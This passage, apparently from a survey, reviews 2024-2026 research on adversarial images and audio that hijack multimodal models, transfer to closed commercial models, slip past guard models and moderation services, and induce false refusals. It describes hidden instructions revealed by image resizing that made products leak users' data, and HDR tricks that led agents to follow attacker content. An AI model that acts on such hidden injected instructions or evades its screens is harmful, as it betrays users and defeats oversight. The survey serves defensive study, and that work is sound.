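An attacker with a model's weights can make nearly any audio architecture misbehave. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked 13 models, computing perturbations separately for each. Nine of the models pass the encoder's vectors to the language model, three convert the sound into tokens from a fixed list, and one does both. The perturbations, disguised as reverberation, made the models misbehave in 79% to 96% of attempts on average, depending on the misbehaviour. SpeechGPT was the exception, at 15% to 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its list of only 1,000 audio tokens, which leaves the attacker few ways to change the input. The attack worked on two other models that use tokens, each with a list of more than 16,300.

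In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) examined whether one perturbation works on several architectures, using models that take sound, video and text. They changed only the sound and counted how many originally correct answers became wrong. On VideoLLaMA2, they compared perturbations made with six objectives, which targeted different parts of the model. Moving the encoder's vectors away from their original directions flipped 89% of correct answers on a set of questions about everyday videos. The next most effective objective, making the model attend more to the sound, flipped 56%, and the remaining four flipped 10% to 19%. Combining all six raised the rate to 96%.

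Hussain and colleagues conclude that attacks on the encoder do not transfer to other architectures. VideoLLaMA2 uses an encoder called BEATs, while Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni use Whisper-style encoders. They measured the cosine similarity between each encoder's vectors for clean and perturbed sound. A perturbation computed on VideoLLaMA2's encoder reduced this similarity to 0.50 on that encoder. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about how to read the other figures, so the similarity was either 0.75 or 0.77 on Qwen 2.5 Omni and either 0.70 or 0.96 on Qwen 3 Omni.

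These figures only partly support the conclusion. A perturbation computed on Qwen 2.5 Omni's own encoder reduced the similarity of that encoder's vectors to only 0.74, so the perturbation computed on VideoLLaMA2's encoder moved them almost as far. VideoLLaMA2's encoder may be easier to disturb. Similarity also does not measure how many answers changed.

Hussain and colleagues do report transfer rates between models for another attack, which lowers the probability of the correct answer. It flipped 10.3% of answers on VideoLLaMA2, 4.6% on Qwen 2.5 Omni and 3.6% on Qwen 3 Omni. But a perturbation computed directly on Qwen 2.5 Omni flipped only 5.1% of its answers, so the attack barely worked on that model even without transfer. A longer search with more training examples raised the attack's success rate on VideoLLaMA2 to 93%, and testing that stronger version on the other models would be more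 informative.

One result even suggests transfer. The perturbation computed on VideoLLaMA2's encoder raised the word error rate of Whisper-large-v2 by 96 percentage points, although Whisper's encoder has a different design. Hussain and colleagues attribute this to distortion, since any loud enough noise will ruin a transcript, but their measurements fit that explanation poorly. The combined attack distorted the sound more but raised the error rate by only 49 points, and an attack with nearly the same distortion as the encoder attack raised it by 10. Adding the unoptimised starting sound, a recording of bells, to the speech at the same loudness as the perturbation would show how much the optimisation contributed.

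### Why the two studies are compatible

Ziv and colleagues changed the speakers and kept the same encoder, whereas Hussain and colleagues changed the encoder. This can explain why perturbations worked on thousands of voices in the first study but lost much of their effect on another model in the second. The studies also had different goals. Ziv and colleagues steered the encoder towards the vectors it produces for a particular sentence, which should be harder on an unfamiliar encoder than spoiling an answer.

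Even on a single encoder, a universal perturbation may work only for some kinds of sound. The encoder attack that flipped 89% of answers about everyday videos flipped 13% of those about musical performances. A perturbation computed on music flipped 89% of answers about music and 2% of those about everyday videos. Ziv and colleagues used only speech recordings, so their high success rates may not extend to other sounds.

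Adversarial perturbations transfer much more easily to closely related models than to models with different architectures. Chen and colleagues computed perturbations on the open models Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini, then sent the perturbed recordings to commercial voice agents based on the same models. Average success rates ranged from 53% to 98% on Microsoft's agent and from 52% to 97% on Mistral AI's, depending on which misbehaviour the attack was meant to cause. They sent only recordings that had already worked on the open models, so these rates overstate how often a new attempt would succeed.

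### Loudness and the comparison with images

The perturbations differ greatly in how audible they are. The limit of 0.02 in the study by Ziv and colleagues is 1% of the waveform's full range. Hussain and colleagues used limits from 0.3 to 1.0, at least 15 times as large. In their encoder attack, the added sound carried about 1.5 times as much energy as the original, according to the signal-to-noise ratio they report. A listener would almost certainly notice this distortion, which they call low, though it might pass for background noise. Chen and colleagues report changes with less than 1/700 of the original's energy, but they compared the result with a copy that already had reverberation, so this figure leaves out the echo.

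The success rates cannot show whether audio encoders are more or less vulnerable than image encoders. There is no common scale for comparing how noticeable a change is when it is 1% of the range in a waveform and 3% in a pixel. Huang and colleagues' universal image perturbations are the closest match to Hussain and colleagues' encoder attack, since both only spoil the encoder's output. But the image study measured lost accuracy on nine unfamiliar encoders, while the audio study measured similarity between vectors under a much looser limit.

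The audio experiments suggest that, as with images, it is better for a screen's second recogniser to have an independently trained encoder. For example, an operator might protect Qwen2-Audio by comparing its transcripts with Whisper's. If both contain nearly the same encoder, a perturbation that makes Qwen2-Audio return "unlock the door" may make Whisper return it too, and the comparison would find no disagreement. In older tests, even two versions of DeepSpeech disagreed on nearly every attacked recording, but those attacks altered one recording at a time to fool one version. The results are therefore weak evidence about perturbations computed to work on thousands of recordings or on several recognisers.

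## Transfer tests on closed commercial models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their main commercial models, so an attacker cannot compute a perturbation directly on those models' image encoders. Attackers usually compute it on public surrogates instead, so every success in the tests below is a case of transfer. Three studies from 2026 found that these perturbations often make current commercial models describe something that is not in the picture.

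### The common test

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, slightly altered a photograph of a butterfly so that a few public encoders embedded it close to a photograph of a person asleep in bed with cats. When they asked closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to describe the altered picture, the models described a person in bed surrounded by cats.

To score an attempt, the researchers also have the closed model describe the target picture. Another language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 usually counts as a success.

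*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, May 2026) and *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) used the same design. Like Nie and colleagues, both groups used 1,000 source images and a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the common 8/255. Yuan's and Nie's groups computed the perturbations on three CLIP encoders. Jia's group added DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, and a small InternVL3 model.

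### Matching parts as well as the whole

All three studies build on two attacks from 2025, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. Many earlier attacks compared only the single vector that an encoder produces for a whole image. Many different perturbations can move that vector towards the target, and some do so by exploiting quirks of the surrogate. M-Attack also compares crops of the two images, and FOA-Attack compares groups of similar patches. In the butterfly example, the encoder would have to represent one part of the altered picture as similar to a cat and another as similar to a blanket. A perturbation that meets these conditions is more likely to contain patterns that other encoders have also learned.

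Jia and colleagues removed local matching, the comparison of patch groups, from their own attack, a successor to FOA-Attack. The average success rate across 100 image pairs and six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 69.2%. Some groups, such as patches of empty background, may have no good counterpart in the target image. FOA-Attack matches them anyway, while the new attack gives them less weight, which raised the success rate by about four points. Success fell to 67.5% without variation in the picture's brightness and colour during the search, so this variation helped about as much as local matching. A perturbation that survives such changes depends less on how one encoder responds to exact pixel values.

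Yuan and colleagues argue that crops and patch groups largely repeat the information in the whole-image vector, so their attack compares only the finer differences between patches. Nie and colleagues use vectors that summarise a whole crop instead of matching patches. They take these vectors from several of the encoder's late layers, and also steer the picture towards written descriptions of the target. With the same three encoders, their attack succeeded in 77.1% of attempts over ten models, compared with 36.2% for M-Attack and 44.0% for FOA-Attack. Matching patches is therefore not the only effective way to find shared features, and a better search can greatly increase transfer without new surrogates.

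### Success rates since 2025

The title of the 2025 M-Attack paper gives a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The three groups measured only 22% to 29% for the same attack on GPT-5.4, a newer model. The newer model was probably harder to fool, though the tests may also have differed. Later attacks have reversed much of this drop. The table shows success rates on GPT-5.4, including those of M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack, two attacks from early 2026.

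| Attack | Yuan and colleagues | Jia and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 23.4% | 21.9% | 29.1% |
| FOA-Attack | 27.3% | 29.6% | 35.0% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 37.9% | 38.3% | 46.5% |
| MPCAttack | Not tested | 39.0% | 43.5% |
| The group's own attack | 44.5% | 67.2% | 77.2% |

Yuan and colleagues tested 15 models. Nine were closed, and three of those were reasoning versions of other models on the list. Their attack succeeded in an average of 59.9% of attempts on the six standard closed models, ranging from 44.5% on GPT-5.4 to 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6. Letting a model reason before answering changed the rate by less than three percentage points. They suggest that the attack corrupts what the model sees before reasoning begins, so reasoning cannot correct it.

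Nie and colleagues call the ten models behind the 77.1% average "frontier commercial" models, but they list at least four of them as open-weight: Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5. Leaving these out would not weaken the result, because the attack succeeded in 77.2% to 85.7% of attempts on the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models, which they list as proprietary.

The newest targets are in the October study. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with these success rates:

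| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

With 1,000 pairs, each rate has a margin of error of about three points, so the difference between Sol and Terra may be due to chance. The gap between the GPT models and the other two is much larger. GPT-5.6 also resisted the older attacks better than its predecessor. M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 45.4% of attempts on GPT-5.5 but in no more than 32.3% on any version of GPT-5.6. The new attack's success rate fell less, from 69.6% to between 55.7% and 61.4%. Because the encoders are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a new encoder or different training caused the drop.

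### How much a success means

The judge is fairly lenient. Yuan and colleagues tell it to ignore fine details and to give 0.5 to 0.7 when two descriptions have the same subject but differ in perspective or leave out details. A dog running on a beach and a dog asleep on a sofa might therefore count as a match. The table shows how often their attack succeeded as they raised the required similarity.

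| Similarity required | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.4% | 94.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| 0.7 | 26.8% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.9 | 3.8% | 12.1% | 4.0% |

At 0.7, where the judge's instructions require the core meaning to agree, the attack still worked in more than a quarter of attempts on GPT-5.4 and more than half on Claude Opus 4.6. The figures for 0.9 are hard to interpret because two accurate descriptions of the same picture may score below 0.9, and the study does not report scores for such pairs.

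Unrelated descriptions rarely pass the 0.5 threshold. Four older attacks that barely work serve as a control, and they succeeded in at most 1% of attempts on the six standard closed models. On the open model Gemma 3, however, the same attacks succeeded in 9% to 16% of attempts at 0.5 and 4% to 10% at 0.9. In tests by Nie and colleagues, ineffective attacks succeeded on Gemma 3 about 1% of the time or less, so something probably went wrong with that model in the May study.

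Yuan and colleagues also checked the results without similarity scores. They extracted up to three nouns from each description of a target and looked for them in the description of the altered picture. With GPT-5.4, at least one noun appeared in 73% of cases and all of them in 20%. With Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 92% and 28%. A common noun such as "man" can match by chance, so a match on all the nouns is better evidence that the model described the target scene. Together with the thresholds, these results suggest that the attack often conveys the target's main subject but seldom the whole scene.

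### Visibility

At a budget of 16/255, the attack by Nie and colleagues moved the average pixel value by about 9 steps out of 255. Neither Nie's team nor Yuan's team asked viewers whether the changes were visible.

Smaller perturbations succeed less often. On three closed models, the May attack succeeded in 60% of attempts at 16/255, 28% at 8/255 and only 4% at 4/255. The September attack's success rate fell from 81% at 16/255 to 48% at 8/255 on six models, two of them open-weight. Both attacks worked best with perturbations that a careful viewer might notice, though the September attack remained a serious threat at 8/255.

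When Nie and colleagues amplified their perturbations, they found outlines of objects from the target picture. One model, Seed 2.0, described an altered picture as a composite scene. The attack thus partly draws a faint second picture over the first, which would help explain why encoders not used in the search also respond to it.

### Agreement between runs and research groups

Yuan and colleagues repeated their attack with different random choices in the search, and success rates varied by two to three percentage points. These repeats do not measure how often a model would give the same wrong answer if it received the same altered picture several times.

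Results vary more between groups. On GPT-5.4, Nie and colleagues measured rates for the older attacks about 4 to 9 points higher than the other groups did. The groups sometimes used different surrogates for these attacks, and their prompts and judges may also have differed. Part of the ten-point gap between the September and October attacks on GPT-5.4 may therefore come from differences in how the groups ran their tests.

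Success rates also depend on which pictures are tested. With the same six models, the October attack succeeded in 85.5% of attempts on the 100 pairs used for detailed tests, but in 75.0% on the full set of 1,000. M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack also did about ten percentage points better on the smaller set, so those pairs were probably easier. Comparisons within the smaller set are still useful, but comparing its success rates with those from the full set would be misleading.

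All three groups used ordinary photographs, most or all of them small. Yuan and colleagues say their method is not designed for screenshots full of text or for line drawings, so the results may not apply to the documents people often send to commercial models.

### Compression, blurring and denoising

Jia and colleagues processed the altered pictures in six ways before sending them to the six commercial models, and more than half of the attempts still succeeded under each. Without processing, 85.5% succeeded. JPEG compression lowered this to 80.3%, keeping only 16 levels per colour to 77.8%, and smoothing the picture while preserving its main edges to 73.7%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered it to 60.5%. Two neural networks trained to clean up images, ComDefend and DISCO, lowered it to 61.8% and 58.7%.

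Yuan and colleagues found that a light blur had a much stronger effect, reducing their attack's average success rate from 60% to 18% on three closed models, and to 3% on GPT-5.4. This is surprising because they designed the attack to favour coarse patterns, which blurring should mostly preserve. JPEG compression made no clear difference, and cropping the edges did not weaken the attack. The October study did not test this blur, so it is unclear whether its attack would have withstood it.

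Neither study shows that these steps restore correct answers, because an attempt counts as a failure whenever the model does not describe the target, even if it misreads the source. The studies also do not report how much worse the processing makes the model at reading unaltered pictures, especially small text. The attackers did not tailor their perturbations to the defences, but they could include blurring in the search, as Jia and colleagues did with changes in brightness and colour.

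No study required an altered picture to both get past a separate detector and mislead the protected model. The companies may run hidden checks, but if so, these checks did not stop most of the attacks. However, the main tests mostly used harmless scenes as source and target pictures, so a filter for harmful content had little reason to block them.

In the closest test, Nie and colleagues used closed models as the filter, asking GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether pictures contained violence, sexual content, illegal activity or shocking scenes. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unsafe originals but 9.1% of the perturbed versions. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 65.7% and 1.0%. Both are general models asked to act as moderators, so the results do not carry over directly to dedicated moderation services.

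### Wrong descriptions and harmful requests

These attacks change how a model describes a picture and how it answers specific questions about it. Across six models, Nie and colleagues reduced accuracy on questions about the source pictures from 60.7% to 16.1%. But none of the three studies tested whether an altered picture makes a closed model comply with a harmful request, so the high success rates for misdescription are compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that image jailbreaks transfer poorly between open models.

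Misdescription can do harm without any jailbreak, because a model that follows legitimate instructions may apply them to a scene that is not there.

### What a secret encoder protects

An attacker who can't access a model's internals has to use surrogates. Transfer from surrogates is less certain to work than a good attack with full access, and it tends to require larger changes to the picture. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the best attack that Jia and colleagues tried failed in 44% of attempts. That failure rate is a obstacle for an attacker who has only one attempt, but with two independent attempts, at least one would succeed about 80% of the time.

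Outsiders cannot measure exactly how much secrecy lowers an attack's success rate, because they cannot run the same attack with full access. But results on open models suggest that the quality of the search can matter more than access to the right encoder. With full access, Zini and colleagues made Qwen2.5-VL describe a chosen picture in 9% of attempts, while Jia and colleagues reached 82% on the 7-billion-parameter version without using its encoder. Jia and colleagues had a slightly larger budget and defined success differently, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain the gap.

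Secrecy probably helps more against jailbreaks, though keeping the encoder secret is not the main reason. Jailbreak images usually failed even on open models that shared an encoder, so a company that used a public encoder but kept the projector and language model secret might lose little of this protection.

A screen with a secret encoder has the same weakness as a closed model, because an attacker can target features that many encoders share. Even comparing the outputs of two closed models from different companies would miss many of these attacks, because both models would often report something close to the attacker's target. Jia and colleagues used the same 1,000 pairs for every model, and their attack succeeded in 75.6% of attempts on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. If both models received the same altered pictures, at least 56.8% of those pictures misled both, since the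 two rates add up to 156.8%.

An ordinary CLIP encoder would be a particularly poor choice for such a check, because all three groups computed their perturbations on CLIP encoders. An adversarially trained encoder was more promising in the experiments by Malik and colleagues, but none of the three studies tested these stronger attacks on one.

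## Tests of deployed filters and guard models

Most filters that companies use check for harmful content, such as nudity or instructions for making weapons, not for signs of manipulation. These filters aren't designed to catch the altered butterfly photograph that closed models described as a person in bed with cats, because both scenes are harmless. Checking the model's answer doesn't help either, because a false description of cats doesn't break any content rules.

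Whether a perturbation transfers to a content filter's encoder matters when either the original image or what the attacker makes it look like is harmful. If an attacker perturbs a harmless photograph so that the protected model describes a violent scene, the filter can flag it only if the perturbation also misleads the filter's encoder. A violent photograph perturbed to look harmless to software can be flagged only if the filter's encoder still reads it correctly. For a jailbreak image, the filter has to rely mainly on the written request and the model's answer.

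### Meta's guard model on ordinary inputs

*Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard model that Meta built from an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model. The guard model can check a prompt (an image with a written request) before the protected model answers, or check the answer together with the prompt. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe content, lists which of 13 categories apply, such as violent crimes, privacy and self-harm.

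Meta trained the guard model on 22,500 labelled prompts and 40,034 labelled answers. People wrote the prompts and paired them with images. Meta's language models wrote both harmless and harmful answers, and Meta used jailbreaks to get the harmful ones. People or a much larger language model then labelled the examples. Chi and colleagues do not mention perturbed images in the training data, and they recommend adversarial training to make the guard more robust.

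The table compares the guard with GPT-4o on Meta's internal test set.

| Model and task | Harmful cases caught | Safe cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, prompts | 62.3% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompts | 84.3% | 48.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, answers | 91.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o, answers | 78.8% | 24.3% |

The comparison favours Meta's model because it was trained on Meta's categories, while GPT-4o was only given a description of them. GPT-4o also sometimes refused to classify, and Chi and colleagues counted those refusals as "unsafe". The difference between the guard's results on prompts and on answers is more informative. If someone sends a picture of several objects and asks how to buy "this", the prompt doesn't show which object they mean, but the answer usually does.

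### Attacks on the prompt check and the answer check

Chi and colleagues also attacked their own guard, with full access to its weights. They used projected gradient descent to change the images in 100 harmful conversations so that the guard was more likely to return "safe". The table shows how many of these conversations the guard then passed.

| Perturbation budget | Harmful prompts passed | Harmful answers passed |
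|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21% | 6% |
| 8/255 | 70% | 22% |
| 128/255 | 82% | 27% |
| 255/255 (any image) | 82% | 27% |

The answer check held up much better because it depends mainly on the text of the answer, which the attacker cannot edit directly. A similar test with text supports this. When Chi and colleagues added an optimised string of characters to the user's prompt, the answer check let through 30% of harmful conversations, up from 16%. When they put the string in the answer itself, it let through 75%. To do that in practice, an attacker would have to make the protected model write the string.

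Chi and colleagues consider these figures a reasonable upper bound, because their attack also had access to the harmful answer, which a real attacker might never see. But the search may have been weak, because it moved pixel values in steps of 0.1. If the values ran from 0 to 1, as is common, one step is about three times the budget of 8/255, so the search could only push each value to one limit or the other. A finer search might have found more images that the guard passes. With no effective limit on the image, the rate may have stopped at 82% because the search failed in the remaining cases, or because the written requests were harmful enough for the guard to flag them with any picture.

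If the search was close to the best possible, running both checks would let through at most 22% of harmful conversations at 8/255, because one image would have to fool both. The real figure could be lower, since the same image might also have to make the protected model give the harmful answer. Chi and colleagues did not test this. They started from answers that were already harmful, so their results measure only the guard.

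### Llama Guard 4

Meta's next guard model, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters and uses the same image encoder as Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, two of the models it is meant to protect, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. According to DeepInfra's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model can check a prompt with several images, unlike its predecessor, and Meta uses it in its own moderation service.

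If a guard model shares Llama 4's encoder, a perturbation that makes a harmless photograph look violent to Llama 4 will probably have the same effect on the guard, so the guard can flag it. But the shared encoder also means that a harmful picture disguised as a harmless one is likely to mislead both models.

A copy of Meta's model card hosted by NVIDIA gives results for Llama Guard 4 at checking answers, on a new internal test set. The model caught 41% of harmful answers when the prompt had one image and 61% when it had several, and it wrongly flagged 9% of safe answers in both cases. The card reports the 41% as a 10-point improvement over Llama Guard 3 Vision, which would put the older model at about 31%. However, Chi and colleagues had measured 91.6% for the older model on the same task.

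The newer test's equal weighting of harm categories cannot explain the gap. Chi and colleagues published an F1 score for each category, which combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that are correct. Those scores average 0.88, whereas the card implies about 0.30 on the new set. The new cases must be much harder or labelled differently. An operator therefore cannot rely on a developer's figure to predict how many harmful answers a guard will catch, even when no one is attacking it.

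### Commercial moderation services

Many companies rent a moderation service instead of running a guard model. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, July 2026) reported an audit of three such services: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. The researchers sent about 600,000 queries, using seven simple ways of altering an image. None of these required a surrogate model, gradients or any knowledge of the service.

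All three services changed some verdicts from unsafe to safe on pictures that people could still recognise. An attacker may therefore not need to compute a perturbation, so transfer isn't the only concern. OpenAI's service changed its verdicts more often on pictures of self-harm than on sexual or violent pictures.

The audit counts only pictures that a service initially flagged, so it measures how stable the verdicts are, not how accurate. Alecci and colleagues compared all three services only on sexual images. They tested other kinds of content only on OpenAI's service, because it is free. They also note that OpenAI's documentation lists sexual content, violence and self-harm as categories for images, but hate and harassment for text only. A hateful picture can therefore pass because the service does not check pictures for hate.

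Systems that edit images also seem to check the text more strictly than the picture. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired 660 safe and unsafe images with nine general instructions and sent all 5,940 combinations to four systems. Google's system refused 87% of requests with a harmful instruction, and OpenAI's refused 82%. When the image was unsafe but the instruction was neutral, such as a request for better quality, the two systems refused only 24% and 22%. When the instruction was harmful, the safety of the picture made almost no difference to how often they refused.

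Yang and colleagues used no perturbations. They also recorded only whether the system edited the picture, not what it produced, so some of the allowed edits may have been harmless. But a system that often accepts plainly violent pictures offers little protection against ones that an attacker has disguised. The exception was sexual content, where the safety of the picture made the largest difference. Yang and colleagues attribute this to long experience with detecting nudity.

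### Harmless pictures that guard models reject

An attacker may also want a guard to raise false alarms. Chi and colleagues say in a footnote that this does not seem a useful goal. Shi, Zhou and colleagues disagree in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, presented in August 2026. In their scenario, a competitor of the targeted service publishes slightly altered photographs of pets or landscapes. People download the photographs and use them in ordinary requests, which the service's guard then refuses.

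The attacker doesn't know what users will ask, so the perturbation has to work with many different requests. Shi and colleagues moved the embedding of each harmless picture towards the embeddings of a varied collection of unsafe images, while raising the guard's probability of returning "unsafe". This variety increased the attack's success rate from 38% with a single unsafe reference image to 85% with a hundred.

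Shi and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM on everyday photographs. They paired each photograph with ten realistic requests that the attack had not used, such as asking for a different background. The guards rejected 70% to 81% of these harmless inputs at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and 76% to 86% at 16/255. On the two guards tested for this, 77% to 81% of attempts also put the picture in a category the attacker had chosen, such as violent or sex-related crimes. Without an attack, the guards rejected almost none of the inputs, but this is not their normal false-positive rate, because Shi and colleagues had replaced any request that triggered an alarm on the original picture.

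Simple image processing reduced the attack's success only a little. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the success rate against Llama Guard 3 Vision fell from 78% to 71% with JPEG compression, and to 67% or 61% with blurring, depending on the type.

Pictures computed for one guard made another guard raise an alarm only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the guards' different encoders. That may be part of the reason, but the search for each perturbation also targeted a single guard's verdict and did nothing to encourage transfer. The attacks on closed models used several surrogates and random variations of the picture, and transferred far better. Other attacks on guards could therefore achieve higher transfer rates than this one.

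Because transfer is low, a service could require two guards with different encoders to agree before it refuses a request. Against this attack, that rule would reduce the induced refusals from about 80% to less than 4%. But it would make evasion easier, because a harmful input would pass if either guard missed it. Refusing whenever either guard raises an alarm would make evasion harder, because an attacker would have to fool both guards, but it would also make false alarms easier to induce. A service could partly avoid this tradeoff by sending inputs to a slower check when the guards disagree.

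Shi and colleagues argue that induced false alarms would reduce users' trust in a service and might lead people to switch off the guard, but did not measure either effect. A rough calculation suggests that the total number of refusals would be a poor warning sign. Suppose a service checks a million harmless prompts a day and wrongly flags 5.2% of them. If 1,000 altered pictures reach it each day and 80% trigger an alarm, false alarms rise from about 52,000 to 52,800, which an operator might not notice. The damage is worse when many people use the same picture. If someone replaces a shop's product photograph with an altered copy and 20,000 customers upload it each day, the guard would refuse about 16,000 of them. An operator could detect this by counting refusals per picture.

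### Separating the screen's refusals from the model's

When a protected model refuses a harmful request, the credit may belong to the guard or to the model's own training. Published results often combine the two. In August 2026, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, showed how an evaluator can count them separately at no extra cost. A guard that blocks a request returns a fixed message, and the protected model never receives the request. The evaluator counts the answers that match this message exactly, then counts the model's own refusals among the rest. The guard's share is

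guard's blocks / (guard's blocks + model's refusals).

They applied this to WildGuard, a guard model that reads only text, placed in front of two open vision-language models. The table gives the results per 100 harmful requests.

| What the guard received | Guard's blocks | Model's refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text, because the request was in the image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The request disguised as a coding or logic problem | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
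| The original request without the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last case can occur in a test if the evaluator's software gives the guard the original request from the benchmark, but it cannot occur in a real service, because an attacker sends only the disguised version. In the other two cases, the model did most or all of the refusing, though the evaluator might credit the guard in a report.

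Guards that could read images blocked far more harmful requests placed in images than text-only guards did. With one of the open models, a multimodal guard blocked 99 of 100 such requests, and a text-only guard blocked none. Total refusals were still close, at 100 and 91, because the model itself refused most of the requests that the text-only guard let through. The other open model, Pixtral, was less inclined to refuse, so its safety depended more on the guard. Attacks on it succeeded 60% of the time without a guard, 2% with the multimodal guard, and 59% and 61% with two text-only guards.

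The guard's share does not measure how many refusals the guard added. Suppose a model alone refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests. A guard blocks 50, but the model would have refused 40 of those anyway. Of the 50 requests that pass the guard, the model refuses 20. The guard's share is 50 of the 70 refusals, or 71%, but it added only 10. An evaluator therefore also needs to test the same model on the same inputs without the guard. Zhang and colleagues found that WildGuard lowered the attack success rate for the disguised requests by 9 to 20 points.

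The evaluator also has to repeat both tests with harmless inputs, because a system that refuses everything is safe but useless. On Google's Gemini models, the defence with the best safety figures refused 74% to 100% of harmless requests.

The same accounting could explain why CIDER, which missed about a fifth of jailbreak inputs, still cut the attack success rate on LLaVA to zero. LLaVA may have refused the missed inputs itself, or those attacks may not have worked anyway. When the attacker wants a wrong description, the evaluator needs the joint success rate described earlier, not a count of refusals.

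Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company's filter or its model refused a request. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues compared a commercial image editor from Alibaba with the open model it is based on. The open model refused nothing, while the commercial version blocked 12% of neutral requests with unsafe images and 7% of requests with harmful instructions. If both use essentially the same model, the company's added software accounts for all of these blocks. The blocks appeared only as error messages, so their exact cause is uncertain.

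### When the screen and the model receive different pictures

A screen can read a picture correctly and still fail because the protected model receives a different version of it. The best-known cause is the resizing weakness covered earlier. In 2019 and 2020, researchers described attacks that use this weakness against image classifiers. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits showed that such attacks also work on commercial AI products.

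Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) reports attacks on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Google Assistant and several other products. The uploaded image looked harmless, but scaling it down revealed readable instructions. In one case, these instructions made the system send a user's private data to the attacker. Checking the original upload with a second encoder would not have helped, because the attack did not rely on an encoder misreading the image. A filter that checked the scaled-down copy might have caught the instructions.

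Brightness data can cause a similar mismatch between what software reads and what people see. Many phones store an ordinary picture with a map of how much a high-dynamic-range (HDR) screen should brighten or darken each part. Older software ignores the map and reads only the ordinary picture. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (November 2026), Shen, Gong and colleagues showed that an attacker can choose the map so that the ordinary and HDR versions show unrelated pictures.

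Shen and colleagues tested 100 sexual images, each hidden behind a harmless ordinary picture, on six commercial moderation services and nine vision-language models. None of the 15 systems detected any of the hidden images. When the researchers sent the same HDR versions as ordinary files, every system detected all 100, so the filters could recognise the content but had not received it in the first test.

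The mismatch also misled AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending emails. A user might see one address in a picture while the agent read another. Five agents each attempted 120 such tasks and followed the attacker's version 95% to 100% of the time. In these cases, the screening system and the protected model may well receive the same picture, and only the user sees something different.

### Screening the pixels that the model receives

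The service can fix the resizing problem by decoding the file, resizing it and cutting any crops before giving the result to both the screen and the protected model. If the model receives several crops, the screen has to check each of them.

A guard with its own fixed input size makes it harder to give the guard and the model the same picture. Llama Guard 3 Vision converts each picture into four tiles of 560 by 560 pixels, while Gemma 3 uses a square of 896 by 896. An operator who combines the two should make the guard's copy from the 896-pixel square, not the original upload. The guard then receives an enlarged version of the model's picture, which may be slightly blurrier but contains nothing from the upload that the model did not get. A guard like Llama Guard 4, which has the same encoder as the models it protects, can use exactly the same pixels as they do.

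The operator of an interface to a closed model may not know how the provider resizes images. According to CyberInsider's *Invisible image hack tricks AI tools into leaking sensitive user data*, Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads so that images don't need to be shrunk. It also recommends showing users the image that the model will receive, and asking for confirmation before the system takes a sensitive action. A size limit would prevent people from sending very detailed documents in one piece.

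When an image contains brightness data, the user must also see the same version as the filter and the model. The simplest way to ensure this is to convert each upload to a plain picture without the brightness map, and give that picture to the filter, the model and every viewer. This removes the hidden version, but also the richer brightness of genuine HDR photographs. Checking both versions for harmful content preserves the HDR photographs, but misses attacks in which both versions look harmless, such as an image that shows a different email address in each version.

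Shen and colleagues therefore built a check that compares the two versions. It first removes differences in overall brightness, which are normal in HDR photographs. It then computes, for each small area,

*d* = 1 − ( *σ*ₓᵧ + *η* ) / √( (*σ*ₓ² + *η*)(*σ*ᵧ² + *η*) ),

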